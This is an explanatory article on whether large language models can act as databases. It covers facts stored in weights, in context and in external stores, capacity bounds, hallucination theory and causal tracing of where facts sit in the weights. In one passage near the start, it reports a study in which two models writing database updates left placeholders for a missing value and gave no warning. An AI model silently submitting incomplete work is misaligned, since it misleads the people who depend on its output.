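# Can a Large Language Model Serve as a Database? Facts in Weights, in Context and in External Stores

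## What a database guarantees and why a transformer is said to lack it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what text comes next from a very large body of text, and it picks up facts in the process. Given the words "The capital of Austria is", a current model will continue with "Vienna" without consulting any reference work. A database gives the same answer by finding the record somebody entered for Austria and returning its contents. Because the answers so often coincide, researchers began to ask around 2019 whether a language model could serve as a database. A common answer today is that it cannot, at least for facts that change. Those who hold this view think such facts belong in a store outside the model, and that software should copy them into the model's input each time a question needs them.

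### What a database promises

A firm's contact directory might contain this fictional entry: Ines Duarte, employer, Halden Marine. Researchers write such facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. A large collection of triples is a knowledge base, which can be treated here as a kind of database. "Knowledge base" is the term used in most of the literature on language models.

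The directory holds one current employer for Duarte, and that entry is authoritative. The designer ensures this by declaring a constraint, a rule that each person has at most one current employer, and the database rejects any write that would add a second, no matter who makes it. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026), a paper on database design, describes the database as "the last point at which a violating write can be deterministically stopped", because the programs that write to it come and go. In the paper's experiment, two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, were asked to write database updates with one value left unspecified. In several cases the models left a placeholder for the missing value and gave no warning. Without a constraint, the database would have stored the placeholder.

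Every query that reaches Duarte's record reads the same entry, so a search for her employer and a search for everyone at Halden Marine will agree. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, point out that a knowledge base has only one way of asking about each relation. If it stores the relation as "works-for" and a user asks for "is-working-for", its accuracy is zero. A database therefore does not tolerate paraphrase, but a badly phrased query fails visibly instead of returning some other company.

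When Duarte moves to Corvo Energy, one write replaces her old employer in the directory. Her date of birth and her former colleagues' employers stay the same. If she asks to be removed, one deletion removes her entry. The directory can also list every entry it holds, or everyone it records at Halden Marine, without omissions.

A query about somebody who is not in the directory returns an empty result. Some systems also record absence as a fact. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Wikidata, a public knowledge base that explicitly lists Alan Turing's spouse as "no value". A similar entry would let the directory distinguish "Duarte has no employer" from "nobody has entered Duarte's employer". Finally, an entry can include its source, such as a letter dated 3 March, so that anyone who doubts the value knows where to check.

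These guarantees don't make the stored value true. If a clerk types the wrong company, the database will return the wrong company every time. Razniewski and colleagues found that Wikidata listed only French citizenship for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who also holds US citizenship. The guarantees cover what happens to a record once it exists, and they hold because of how the software works. Kim and Ailamaki (2026) explain in *Confining Nondeterminism* that a database's operations are deterministic functions over explicit state, so nobody needs to look inside the machine to find out whether a transaction went through.

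### How a transformer produces an answer

Most large language models today use a neural network design called the transformer. Software first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information to each position in the text from other positions, weighted by how relevant they appear, and another network transforms the vector at each position. Training sets the numbers that control these calculations, which are called the model's weights or parameters.

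At the end the model has a vector $h$ for the last position. It multiplies that vector by a matrix $W$, adds a vector $b$, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary:

$$p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked at each step.

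When asked "Who employs Ines Duarte?", the model produces a probability for each possible next token. If "Halden" is the most likely, the answer begins with "Halden". The model does not look up a row for Duarte. The blogger tsp (2026) writes in *LLMs Do Not Remember Facts, They Encode Patterns* that a database asked for Austria's capital returns the stored string, while the network transforms the prompt until "Vienna" becomes overwhelmingly likely. The model assigns probabilities to continuations of text, and it can assign a high probability to a false one. When Razniewski and colleagues tested GPT-3, one of the largest models of 2021, it correctly gave "London" as Turing's birthplace with 83% confidence. For LeCun's citizenship, it gave France 67%, Canada 26% and the United States a very low score.

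This procedure does not write to the weights, which developers normally freeze after training. The model also carries nothing over from one call to the next. When a chat product recalls last week's conversation, it does so because other software stored the text and sent it to the model again.

That leaves three places where Duarte's employer could be recorded. It could be in the weights, if enough training text mentioned it. Answering from the weights without looking anything up is called parametric recall. It could also be in the context, which is all the text the model receives in one call. Or it could be in an external store, such as the directory, where it has no effect on the answer until something copies it into the context. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls these parametric, contextual and external memory, and adds a fourth type for histories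 of events, which in practice also needs a store. It notes that researchers disagree about whether a retrieved document counts as external or contextual. Specifying the moment resolves most of this disagreement, because the document starts in the store and a copy of it then enters the context.

Kim and Ailamaki compare each of the three places to part of a database. The weights correspond to a materialized view, a saved result computed from other data. This view is lossy and does not change between training runs, and it has no address for any single fact, no delete operation and no trail back to the source. The context corresponds to a buffer pool, the working area into which a database loads the data it currently needs. The external record corresponds to the base data. Kim and Ailamaki argue that today's research agents (language models that plan and run multi-step studies) lack an external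 record, or at least a versioned one.

Retrieval-augmented generation is the standard way to move facts from an external store into the context. The system first divides its documents into passages and indexes them, often by turning each passage into a vector so that passages on similar subjects lie close together. It then turns each question into a vector too, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the context with the question. The model generates its answer token by token as usual, with no change to its weights, but its context now includes "Duarte joined Corvo Energy in March".

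### The knowledge-base proposal and its critics

The proposal that started the debate was much more favourable to storing facts in weights. Petroni and colleagues built a test called LAMA, which turns triples into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checks whether a model ranks the right word first. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it fills the blank correctly. They saw advantages over a knowledge base, since nobody has to design a schema or label data, and users can ask about any relation.

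The best model Petroni and colleagues tested was BERT-large, a Google model from 2018 that fills blanks in text. It ranked the right word first for 32.3% of some 34,000 Wikidata facts. A conventional system that extracts triples from text scored 33.8%, but it was given the sentences stating the facts and generous help in matching names. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but only 24.3% on relations where a subject can have many correct objects and an object many subjects. Always guessing the most common answer for each relation scored 22% overall, so a fair part of BERT-large's 32.3% may require no knowledge of the particular subject. Petroni and colleagues warned that the model could have learned which words tend to occur together.

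A year later, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested models on real questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences. They further trained T5, a family of Google models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters, to answer questions without supporting text, a task they named closed-book question answering. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, the smallest model scored 25.9 and the largest 32.6. Extra training on filling in names and dates raised the largest model's score to 34.8, compared with 41.5 for the best system that could search for documents. On WebQuestions, their strongest model scored 42.8, compared with 42.4 for the best searching system in their comparison.

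Roberts and colleagues then read through 150 answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were clearly wrong. For one of the others, a question about who is secretary of state for Northern Ireland, the answer key had Karen Bradley and T5 gave her predecessor, James Brokenshire. Roberts and colleagues classed the question as unanswerable without a date. That is fair to the model, but the case resembles that of Duarte's employer, because the value was once correct and someone has since replaced it. Although they were advocating the closed-book approach, their conclusion already contains much of the later case against using a model as a database. The model spreads knowledge through its parameters in a way nobody can explain, it produces realistic-looking false answers when unsure, training does not guarantee that it learns any given fact, and nobody can explicitly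 update or remove a fact.

Other critics questioned the test scores. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) cites Poerner and colleagues, who attributed BERT's performance to names that give the answer away, and other groups, who found that answers changed under paraphrase or negation. On the opposing side, Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, set two requirements, that a model can store a large number of facts about a large number of entities and that users can query them. They reported experiments on millions of facts as a proof of concept that models "can indeed serve as knowledge bases".

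Much of this dispute is about the definition. Heinzerling and Inui's two requirements don't cover changing a fact, listing the contents or admitting a gap. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) cites a stricter list by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who ask for access, editing, consistency across equivalent wordings, reasoning and explainability. Razniewski and colleagues are stricter still on the points a database administrator would care about, including deletion, provenance and whether a system "knows what it knows". A model could pass the two-part test and fail the others without contradiction. The longer lists are the relevant ones for storing a fact like Duarte's employer, because the difficulty begins when she changes jobs.

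After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the objection reached the general public through analogies. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) opens with a Xerox photocopier that altered a floor plan. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13 because the machine's compression treated the labels as similar enough to store only once. The copy was easy to read, and nothing in it looked wrong. Chiang argued that a language model compresses the web in a similarly lossy way, so hallucinations (fluent but false answers) are to be expected when it reconstructs text after most of the original has been discarded.

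*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, argued that a blurry JPEG is the wrong kind of compression to compare with a language model. It proposed frozen orange juice instead: training removes the randomness from human writing as a factory removes water from juice, and generation adds randomness back to produce some version of the original. A blurry JPEG would still contain a trace of Duarte's employer. Under the juice analogy, training may have removed that detail because it could easily have been different, and the model would then generate a plausible employer for someone like her.

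Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared them to a "lossy encyclopedia", though he counted the phrase among his "questionable analogies". He was responding to a complaint that a model could not produce a working project skeleton for a particular circuit board and display. He advised giving the model a correct example and treating it as a tool that acts on facts presented to it. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle that teaches AI literacy, includes a card headed "ChatGPT is not a database". These comparisons help predict which questions a model will answer badly, namely those that depend on exact and rarely written details. But they don't measure a model's accuracy, and a compressed file can still be excellent.

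### The argument in six premises

The case against using a model as a database, together with the usual remedy, comes down to a short chain.

1. The weights hold a bounded number of facts.
2. No fact has a single record in the weights.
3. A model does not reliably return the facts its weights encode, cannot reliably list them, and does not reliably report that a fact is absent.
4. Nobody can cleanly change or delete one fact in the weights.

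Facts that change must therefore be stored outside the weights, and software must add them to the context at each call. This works only if two further conditions hold.

5. The model reads the current value from its context.
6. The store keeps that value current.

The chain is an assembly. Its parts come from people with different purposes, some of whom would not sign the whole.

*KARLA* (2026), a paper on connecting models to large knowledge bases, cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li for a storage limit of about two bits per parameter and treats that limit as a reason to store facts outside the parameters. Chiang's thought experiment also assumes limited capacity, though informally, with a private server that has room for only one per cent of the web.

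*An Explicit World Model Based on Data-First Ontology* (2026) states the premise about records most formally. It argues that users can only run a model on an input or change its weights, and that neither operation takes a record's identifier, so there is no command to read or patch "entry 4071". This seems right as a description of the interface, but it does not settle the empirical question of whether a fact might still have a findable location in the weights.

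Razniewski and colleagues are the main proponents of the third premise. (A fact counts as encoded if at least one favourable prompt gets the model to reproduce it.) In their examples, GPT-3's top continuation of "Alan Turing married" was "Sara Lavington", though Turing never married. It named Sally Ride as the first woman on the moon. Listing the Turing Award winners would have required going deep into the model's ranked continuations, where true and false names mix, while Wikidata held all 73. The examples are hand-picked and the model dates from 2020, so they illustrate the complaint but don't show how often current models go wrong.

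The same paper illustrates the difficulty of changing facts in a model with an error by GPT-3, which named Warrington as the town where Turing died. He died in Wilmslow. A curator can correct such an entry in a knowledge base in one step, but GPT-3's answer did not show which parameters or training text to change. Razniewski and colleagues guessed that the error came from reports of a memorial plaque at Warrington Crescent in London, but could not confirm it. Five years later, in *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory systems, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly judged that external stores have the strongest support for provenance and deletion logs, while memory inside the model has the weakest support for auditing and deletion.

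Using an external store has the widest support. Razniewski and colleagues mention it as a promising combination, Willison and tsp recommend it, and *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes writing facts into the prompt, for the model to process afresh, as the dominant approach to memory in deployed systems. Kim and Ailamaki propose a stricter design, in which a claim that originates in the weights can enter the record only if a program has run and produced it. They have not yet reported results.

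Of the four opening premises, premise 4 matters most for facts that change. If Duarte changes jobs after training has ended, frozen weights cannot contain the new employer, so someone must either supply it from outside or alter the weights. A reader who thinks the weights have ample room can reject premise 1 and still want Duarte's employer in a directory. Premises 1 and 3 matter more for settled facts, such as Turing's place of death, where they would still be reasons to look the fact up. If somebody found a way to edit single facts with little compute and without side effects, the argument would lose its main support for small sets of changing facts, though the worry about unreliable recall would remain.

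Premises 5 and 6 concern the remedy and come from people who build such systems. Zhang and colleagues warn that text "visible" to a model in a long context is not automatically usable, and *KARLA* notes that a model may ignore the passages it receives. Han and colleagues observe that a system with a retriever or a very long context can still lack reliable memory, because someone or something must decide what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. Suppose Duarte has moved to Corvo Energy, but the system answers that she works at Halden Marine. The directory may never have received the change, or it may have correctly supplied "Corvo Energy" while the model answered from an older mention earlier in the context. These two faults need different repairs, even though the user sees the same wrong answer.

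## How many facts the weights can hold

A counting argument proves the first premise, that the weights hold a bounded number of facts. A model with a single two-bit parameter has four possible settings, and each setting gives one most likely answer to a given question. If Ines Duarte could come from any of seven countries, the four settings produce at most four different answers, so no training can make the model name at least three of the countries as its most likely answer.

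Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, apply the same count to whole databases. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ settings. Each fact joins a name, an attribute and a value, and attribute $a$ has $|V_a|$ possible values. For $N$ people, somebody could fill in the database in $\left(\prod_a |V_a|\right)^N$ different ways. If training is to be able to fit any of these databases, there must be at least one setting for each:

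$$2^{bP} \ge \Big(\prod_a |V_a|\Big)^N \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P \ge \frac{N}{b}\sum_a \log_2 |V_a|$$

The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of people. The proof assumes nothing specific to transformers, so a better architecture can't avoid this limit. It does assume that the facts are arbitrary. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that no such limit exists for a single database fixed in advance, because an engineer could write that database into the model's design and leave no parameters to train.

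Houliston and colleagues' own test data make a convenient example. They gave each fictional person a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), a current address (213) and an occupation (100). One person then costs

$$\log_2 7 + \log_2 16{,}800 + \log_2 213 + \log_2 100 \approx 31.2 \text{ bits}$$

and the birth date accounts for nearly half of that. If every bit of a 16-bit parameter could hold facts, two parameters per person would be enough. Parameters in trained models seem to hold far less, and a common estimate is 2 bits each. At that rate a person takes about 15.6 parameters, and four facts about each of 8 billion people take about 125 billion.

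### How many bits a parameter holds in practice

The 2-bit estimate comes from Allen-Zhu and Li. They generated biographies of up to 10 million fictional people and trained GPT-2-style models, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on that text alone. Each person's employer was one of 263 companies, for instance, so that fact takes about 8 bits to store. They took the probability a model assigned to the correct names and values and estimated how many bits its weights must hold to predict them that well.

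When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The result held for deep and shallow models, and even for models without the feed-forward layers that many researchers regard as the main store of facts. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

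These were ideal conditions, and the amount a model stores depends heavily on how often its training text repeats a fact and on what surrounds it. With 100 appearances per fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li kept the 100 appearances but mixed in seven parts of junk text for each part of useful text, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it. Putting a marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web domain name might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

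Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small GPT-style models on random strings of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the dataset grew, the total number of bits memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Most of the bits in a parameter are evidently not available for storing facts, at least with current training methods. The researchers note that training may miss better settings, so their measurements are lower bounds on what the architecture could hold.

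*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats this kind of measurement with small transformers that memorise random labels and finds only 0.78 bits per parameter. Houliston and colleagues don't report a figure in bits, but their models needed about 8.14 parameters for each additional fact. A fact in their data averages 7.8 bits, so that is just under 1 bit per parameter.

| Measurement | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter | Parameters for four facts about 8 billion people |
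|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | 3.6 | 69 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 appearances per fact | 2 | 125 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 appearances per fact | 1 | 250 billion |
| Houliston and colleagues | Biographical questions, at least 95% correct | 0.96 | 260 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 320 billion |

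The estimates differ by a factor of almost five, but this is less of a concern than it seems because the methods differ too. Morris and colleagues count partial knowledge of a string, whereas Houliston and colleagues require nearly every answer to be right, and they used different models, training lengths and material. Within each experiment, capacity grows roughly linearly with parameter count. A bigger concern is that the largest of these models had about half a billion parameters, so applying the figures to a frontier model means extrapolating a long way.

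### Memorising facts compared with looking them up

Houliston and colleagues then compared memorising with using a tool. They trained Llama-style models from scratch, with two layers and between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters. Some models answered biographical questions directly, while others queried a database and put the returned value into a sentence. For each number of facts, the researchers looked for the smallest model that answered at least 95% of the questions correctly.

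Without the tool, the required model size grew by about 8.14 parameters per fact, though a little more slowly for small databases, for reasons the theorem doesn't explain. With the tool, the required size stopped growing at about 1,000 facts. Models trained on fewer facts had mostly memorised the answers, even though they had access to a database. When given a database of new facts, these models did worse than a program that always gives the same well-chosen answer. Models trained on more than about 1,000 facts could query the new database successfully. They had learned a general lookup procedure, apparently because memorising so many facts was harder than learning to look them up.

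Houliston and colleagues also prove that a small transformer can carry out this procedure. It needs at most eight blocks, each with one attention step and one feed-forward step, to query a store of any size. Given the question "Where was Ines Duarte born?", it works roughly as follows.

1. The first block records the position of each token.
2. The second and third blocks compare the start of the question with the opening phrase for every attribute, and mark the end of the phrase that matches, here "Where was".
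3. The fourth block works out the length of the name from the distance between that mark and the question mark. The model can now write "FIND birthplace FOR".
4. The fifth, sixth and seventh blocks keep track of how far back the name lies and copy it into the query, one token at a time.
5. The eighth block closes the query. When the database replies, a similar copying operation puts the value into the answer.

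The number of parameters grows no faster than the square of the number of attributes, and it doesn't depend on how many people or values the database contains. The construction needs fixed question templates and a database that always returns the right value. It proves only that suitable weights exist, but the experiment with tiny models suggests that ordinary training can find them.

The last comparison used three pretrained SmolLM 2 models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and three pretrained Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) each model either to memorise between 500 and 50,000 facts or to fetch them with the tool. They then checked its general ability with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a passage. Models that learned to use the tool kept nearly all of their original score,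 while those that memorised facts scored lower, especially small models with many facts to learn. Even the larger models' scores fell beyond 10,000 facts. Memorising also changed the models' word probabilities on unrelated prompts much more than learning the tool did.

The model learned to use the tool in fewer than 20 training steps, but needed thousands to memorise the largest set of facts. Recalling a memorised answer is more efficient, though, because the model doesn't have to write a query and wait for a reply. Training on the tool was also slightly unstable, and the researchers had to stop it early so that the model wouldn't lose other abilities.

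Houliston and colleagues attribute the damage partly to limited capacity, but this seems unlikely to be the main cause. Fifty thousand facts at 7.8 bits each come to 390,000 bits, or about 195,000 parameters at the usual rate of two bits per parameter. That is about 0.14% of the smallest model and 0.002% of the largest. Even if pretraining had filled every parameter, the new facts would need to displace very little. The damage probably arises more because fine-tuning changes many weights that also serve other purposes, which the researchers also name as a factor. The size of the drop is therefore better evidence about fine-tuning than about the counting bound.

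### Facts that share structure

Real facts are less random than those in the experiments. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the city where a person works follows from the employer's headquarters, so a model that has learned where the headquarters is needs no extra capacity to store each employee's city. Houliston and colleagues tested a stronger version of this by making people with the same family name increasingly likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation. The model size needed for 95% recall fell as the correlation rose.

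Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, reach the same conclusion from theory. If one fact settles the answers to ten questions, the model only has to store that fact. When they fine-tuned models on data of this kind, the models could handle more questions before their recall broke down. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, connects this with how models generalise. Training keeps what helps to predict text and discards the rest, and the model comes to represent similar things close together. Training is therefore more likely to keep a pattern that recurs in thousands of documents than a stranger's date of birth, which hardly ever helps prediction.

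Compression has a limit, though. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. General knowledge may narrow it to the years between 1500 and 2025, but identifying the right one still takes about 9 bits. The counting bound still holds if "facts" means whatever remains after a model has exploited every regularity. Under that definition, however, the facts in Wikipedia are hard to count, because nobody knows how much of the text follows from the rest.

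*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) appears to challenge the bound more directly. The paper considers $N$ subjects with $R$ relations each, where every relation pairs subjects with answers at random. It proves that a one-layer transformer can memorise all $NR$ facts with an embedding dimension of only $6R\log N + 1$. The embedding dimension is the length of the vector that represents each token, and going from a thousand subjects to a million would only double its $6R\log N$ term. Random facts have no structure to exploit, so the model may seem to be storing them in very little space.

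The number of parameters grows in proportion to the information in the facts, because every subject has its own vector. The table of vectors has $N$ rows of about $R\log N$ numbers, so its size grows as $NR\log N$, and the facts contain about $NR\log_2 N$ bits. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total parameter count is similar to that of other designs. In their experiments, 4,096 subjects with 16 relations needed vectors of length 128. The table then holds about 520,000 numbers for about 690,000 bits of facts. That ratio is in line with the other estimates of bits per parameter.

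The paper's contribution is to explain where the facts are stored. In earlier work such as *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), the matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers store the associations, so those layers have to grow with the number of facts. In the geometric solution, each subject's vector is a sum of its answers, one for each relation, and a small feed-forward network selects the answer for the relation in the question. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this by freezing a trained network and replacing the subjects' vectors with ones that encoded new random facts. The network answered many questions about the new facts correctly.

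### How limited capacity can produce confident errors

A database that runs out of disk space rejects the next write. A model has no such moment, and several recent papers ask what happens to its answers instead. Wang and colleagues separate two kinds of error. Suppose every question has $K$ equally likely answers. The model has seen the answers to $M$ questions, which make up a share $s$ of all the questions it may face, and it has $B$ bits of memory. Its error rate $\mathcal{E}$ is then at least

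$$\mathcal{E} \ge s\,\delta^{\star}(B/M) + (1-s)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

where $\delta^{\star}(r)$ is the lowest error rate achievable with $r$ bits per fact. The second term covers questions whose answers the model never saw, where it can only guess. The first covers facts that it did see but stored too coarsely. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits are enough for 48 facts. Spread the same 160 bits over 500 facts, and the model must get at least 65% of them wrong.

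Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern by teaching random facts to Qwen3 and DeepSeek models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. Errors on facts the models had seen rose with the number of facts, and a larger set of added weights delayed the rise. The models failed on reworded questions before they failed on direct ones. The researchers acknowledge that the size of the added set is only a rough stand-in for $B$, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect more than the formula.

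None of this explains why a wrong answer would sound confident, since a model short of memory could in principle give a vague answer or answer "I don't know". Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that under certain conditions neither would be the best use of its memory. They consider a model that receives a claim and outputs a confidence score for whether the claim is a known fact. They make the task easy by including every true fact in training and counting every other claim as false.

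If the facts are random and very sparse among the plausible claims, and the penalty for error is the logarithmic one common in training, the optimal model gives every true fact the same high confidence. It gives most false claims a confidence of zero. But it gives the remaining fraction $q$ of false claims exactly the confidence it gives to facts, and the memory available per fact determines that fraction:

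$$\text{bits per fact} = \log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

It is as if the model keeps a short fingerprint of each fact. A true claim always matches its fingerprint, but a small fraction of false ones also match by accident. In one experiment, Guo and Li trained a model to recognise 10,000 random 13-digit numbers out of 10 trillion. With 10 bits per number, about one false number in 1,024 would pass, or almost 10 billion in total. Raising the confidence needed for an answer doesn't help, because any threshold that lets the true numbers through also lets these through.

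The trained models came fairly close to the theory. Small transformers that learned 15,145 random strings gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones, and used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. For a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, the excess was 14 to 22%. Placing more emphasis on recalling true facts made the small models accept more false ones. However, these were yes-or-no judgements about random strings, which is quite different from a chatbot inventing someone's employer.

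When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too short for the number of facts, 78 to 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. An example would be giving the name of Duarte's university when asked for her employer. They suggest that these errors resemble the way language models mix up related facts, but they have not tested this in pretrained models.

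A shortage of capacity is only one possible cause of false answers. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) reviews others, including evaluations that reward guessing and facts that occur too rarely in the training text. Both could affect a model with spare capacity, so a confident error from a frontier model is not evidence that its weights are full.

### What the bound means for frontier models

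The developers of most leading models don't disclose parameter counts, but the largest open-weight model that Li tested has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 2 bits each, these could hold 3.2 trillion bits, or 400 gigabytes. Four facts about everyone alive would take up about 8% of that. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate, based on a rough guess about how many bits of knowledge the text contains, that even 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Li cites a much less generous estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters. A 1.6-trillion-parameter model might just be large enough for that, with limited room left for everything else.

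Larger models do appear to recall more obscure facts. Li put 1,400 questions of graded difficulty to 93 open-weight models and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have been catching up quickly on tests of reasoning. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that such models store nearly as much as ordinary ones of the same total size. Some of the correlation comes from the design of the test, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed. It is harder to explain by the test's design why newer models did no better than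 older ones.

The bound hardly matters for a firm's directory. Records of the same kind for 10,000 employees would fit into about 156,000 parameters, so lack of room is a poor reason to keep Duarte's employer out of the weights. A more practical obstacle is that the training text would have to repeat the fact hundreds of times for the model to store it efficiently, and most text about the world never mentions her. The bound matters more for collections that keep growing, such as a bank's transactions or a retailer's orders. These will eventually outgrow any fixed set of weights, while the eight-block model could keep querying them without extra parameters.

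## Whether a fact has one place in the weights

A model could have ample room to store Duarte's employer and still have nothing like her directory entry, which has one location that every query reads. According to Premise 2, the weights contain no such record for any fact. Most of the research has focused on where facts are stored, starting with the feed-forward network in each transformer layer.

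### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that a feed-forward network has nearly the same form as a memory that stores values under keys. If $x$ is the vector at one position in the text, the network computes

$$FF(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

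Each row $k_i$ of the matrix $K$ is a key, and the matching row $v_i$ of $V$ is its value. The network scores $x$ against every key, and the function $f$ turns each score into a coefficient $m_i$, usually by setting negative scores to zero. The network then adds up the values, each multiplied by its coefficient. Researchers call a key together with its value a neuron. In the simplest version of this picture, one neuron would respond to text about France's capital, and its value would make "Paris" more likely.

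The formula above mixes the values of every key that matches to some degree, whereas a database returns only the value stored under the one matching key. Geva and colleagues examined this in a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. They picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the passages. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to subject matter, such as television shows. In the upper layers, a key's value predicted the next word of its top passage up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

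The paper that established the key-value reading also contains good evidence against the idea that each key corresponds to one fact. The keys respond to patterns in text, few of which look like facts. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of the keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction was a word that none of its individual values ranked first. When a value did agree with the layer, the word was a common one, such as "the" or "of", 60% of the time.

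### Tracing "The capital of France is"

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for facts using causal tracing, a method that interferes with a model while it completes a prompt such as "The capital of France is".

1. Run the model normally and save the vector at every position after every layer. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Add random noise to the input vector for "France" and run the model again. It no longer has a clear signal about which country the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
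3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one position and one layer put back the vector from the normal run. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that vector carried information the answer depends on.
4. Do the same for every other position and layer, and map the results.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points, or nearly half. Restoring only the feed-forward networks' contributions at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

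Meng and colleagues inferred that the model retrieves the fact in two steps. While it processes "France", feed-forward networks in the middle layers add properties of France, including its capital, to the vector for that word. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant property to the position of "is", where the model predicts "Paris". They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, so even their hypothesis only narrows a fact's location to a region of the network.

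The trace also locates a fact only roughly. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector after layer 15 contains the contributions of every earlier layer. Restoring that vector shows that the information had arrived by that layer, but not which weights supplied it. The feed-forward version of the trace narrows this down somewhat, but researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once, sometimes ten.

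### What later studies found

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing identifies where a fact can be changed. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Many of the traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the layers normally altered by editing methods based on causal tracing. They then overwrote each fact at various layers, and this worked well at almost every layer they tried. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding where the trace had located each fact raised this only to 94.8%. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the old fact was stored, since the new weights could override it while it remains intact elsewhere.

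The region used for recall differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that recall depends mainly on feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL and the LLaMA models, but on early attention layers in the Qwen models. None of the possible causes examined in the paper, including the size of the feed-forward layers, the number of attention heads and the vocabulary, explained the difference.

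A single model may store the same fact more than once. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of neurons where suppressing either one barely affects the model's recall of a fact, but suppressing both markedly reduces it. Each neuron in a pair may also help to store other facts.

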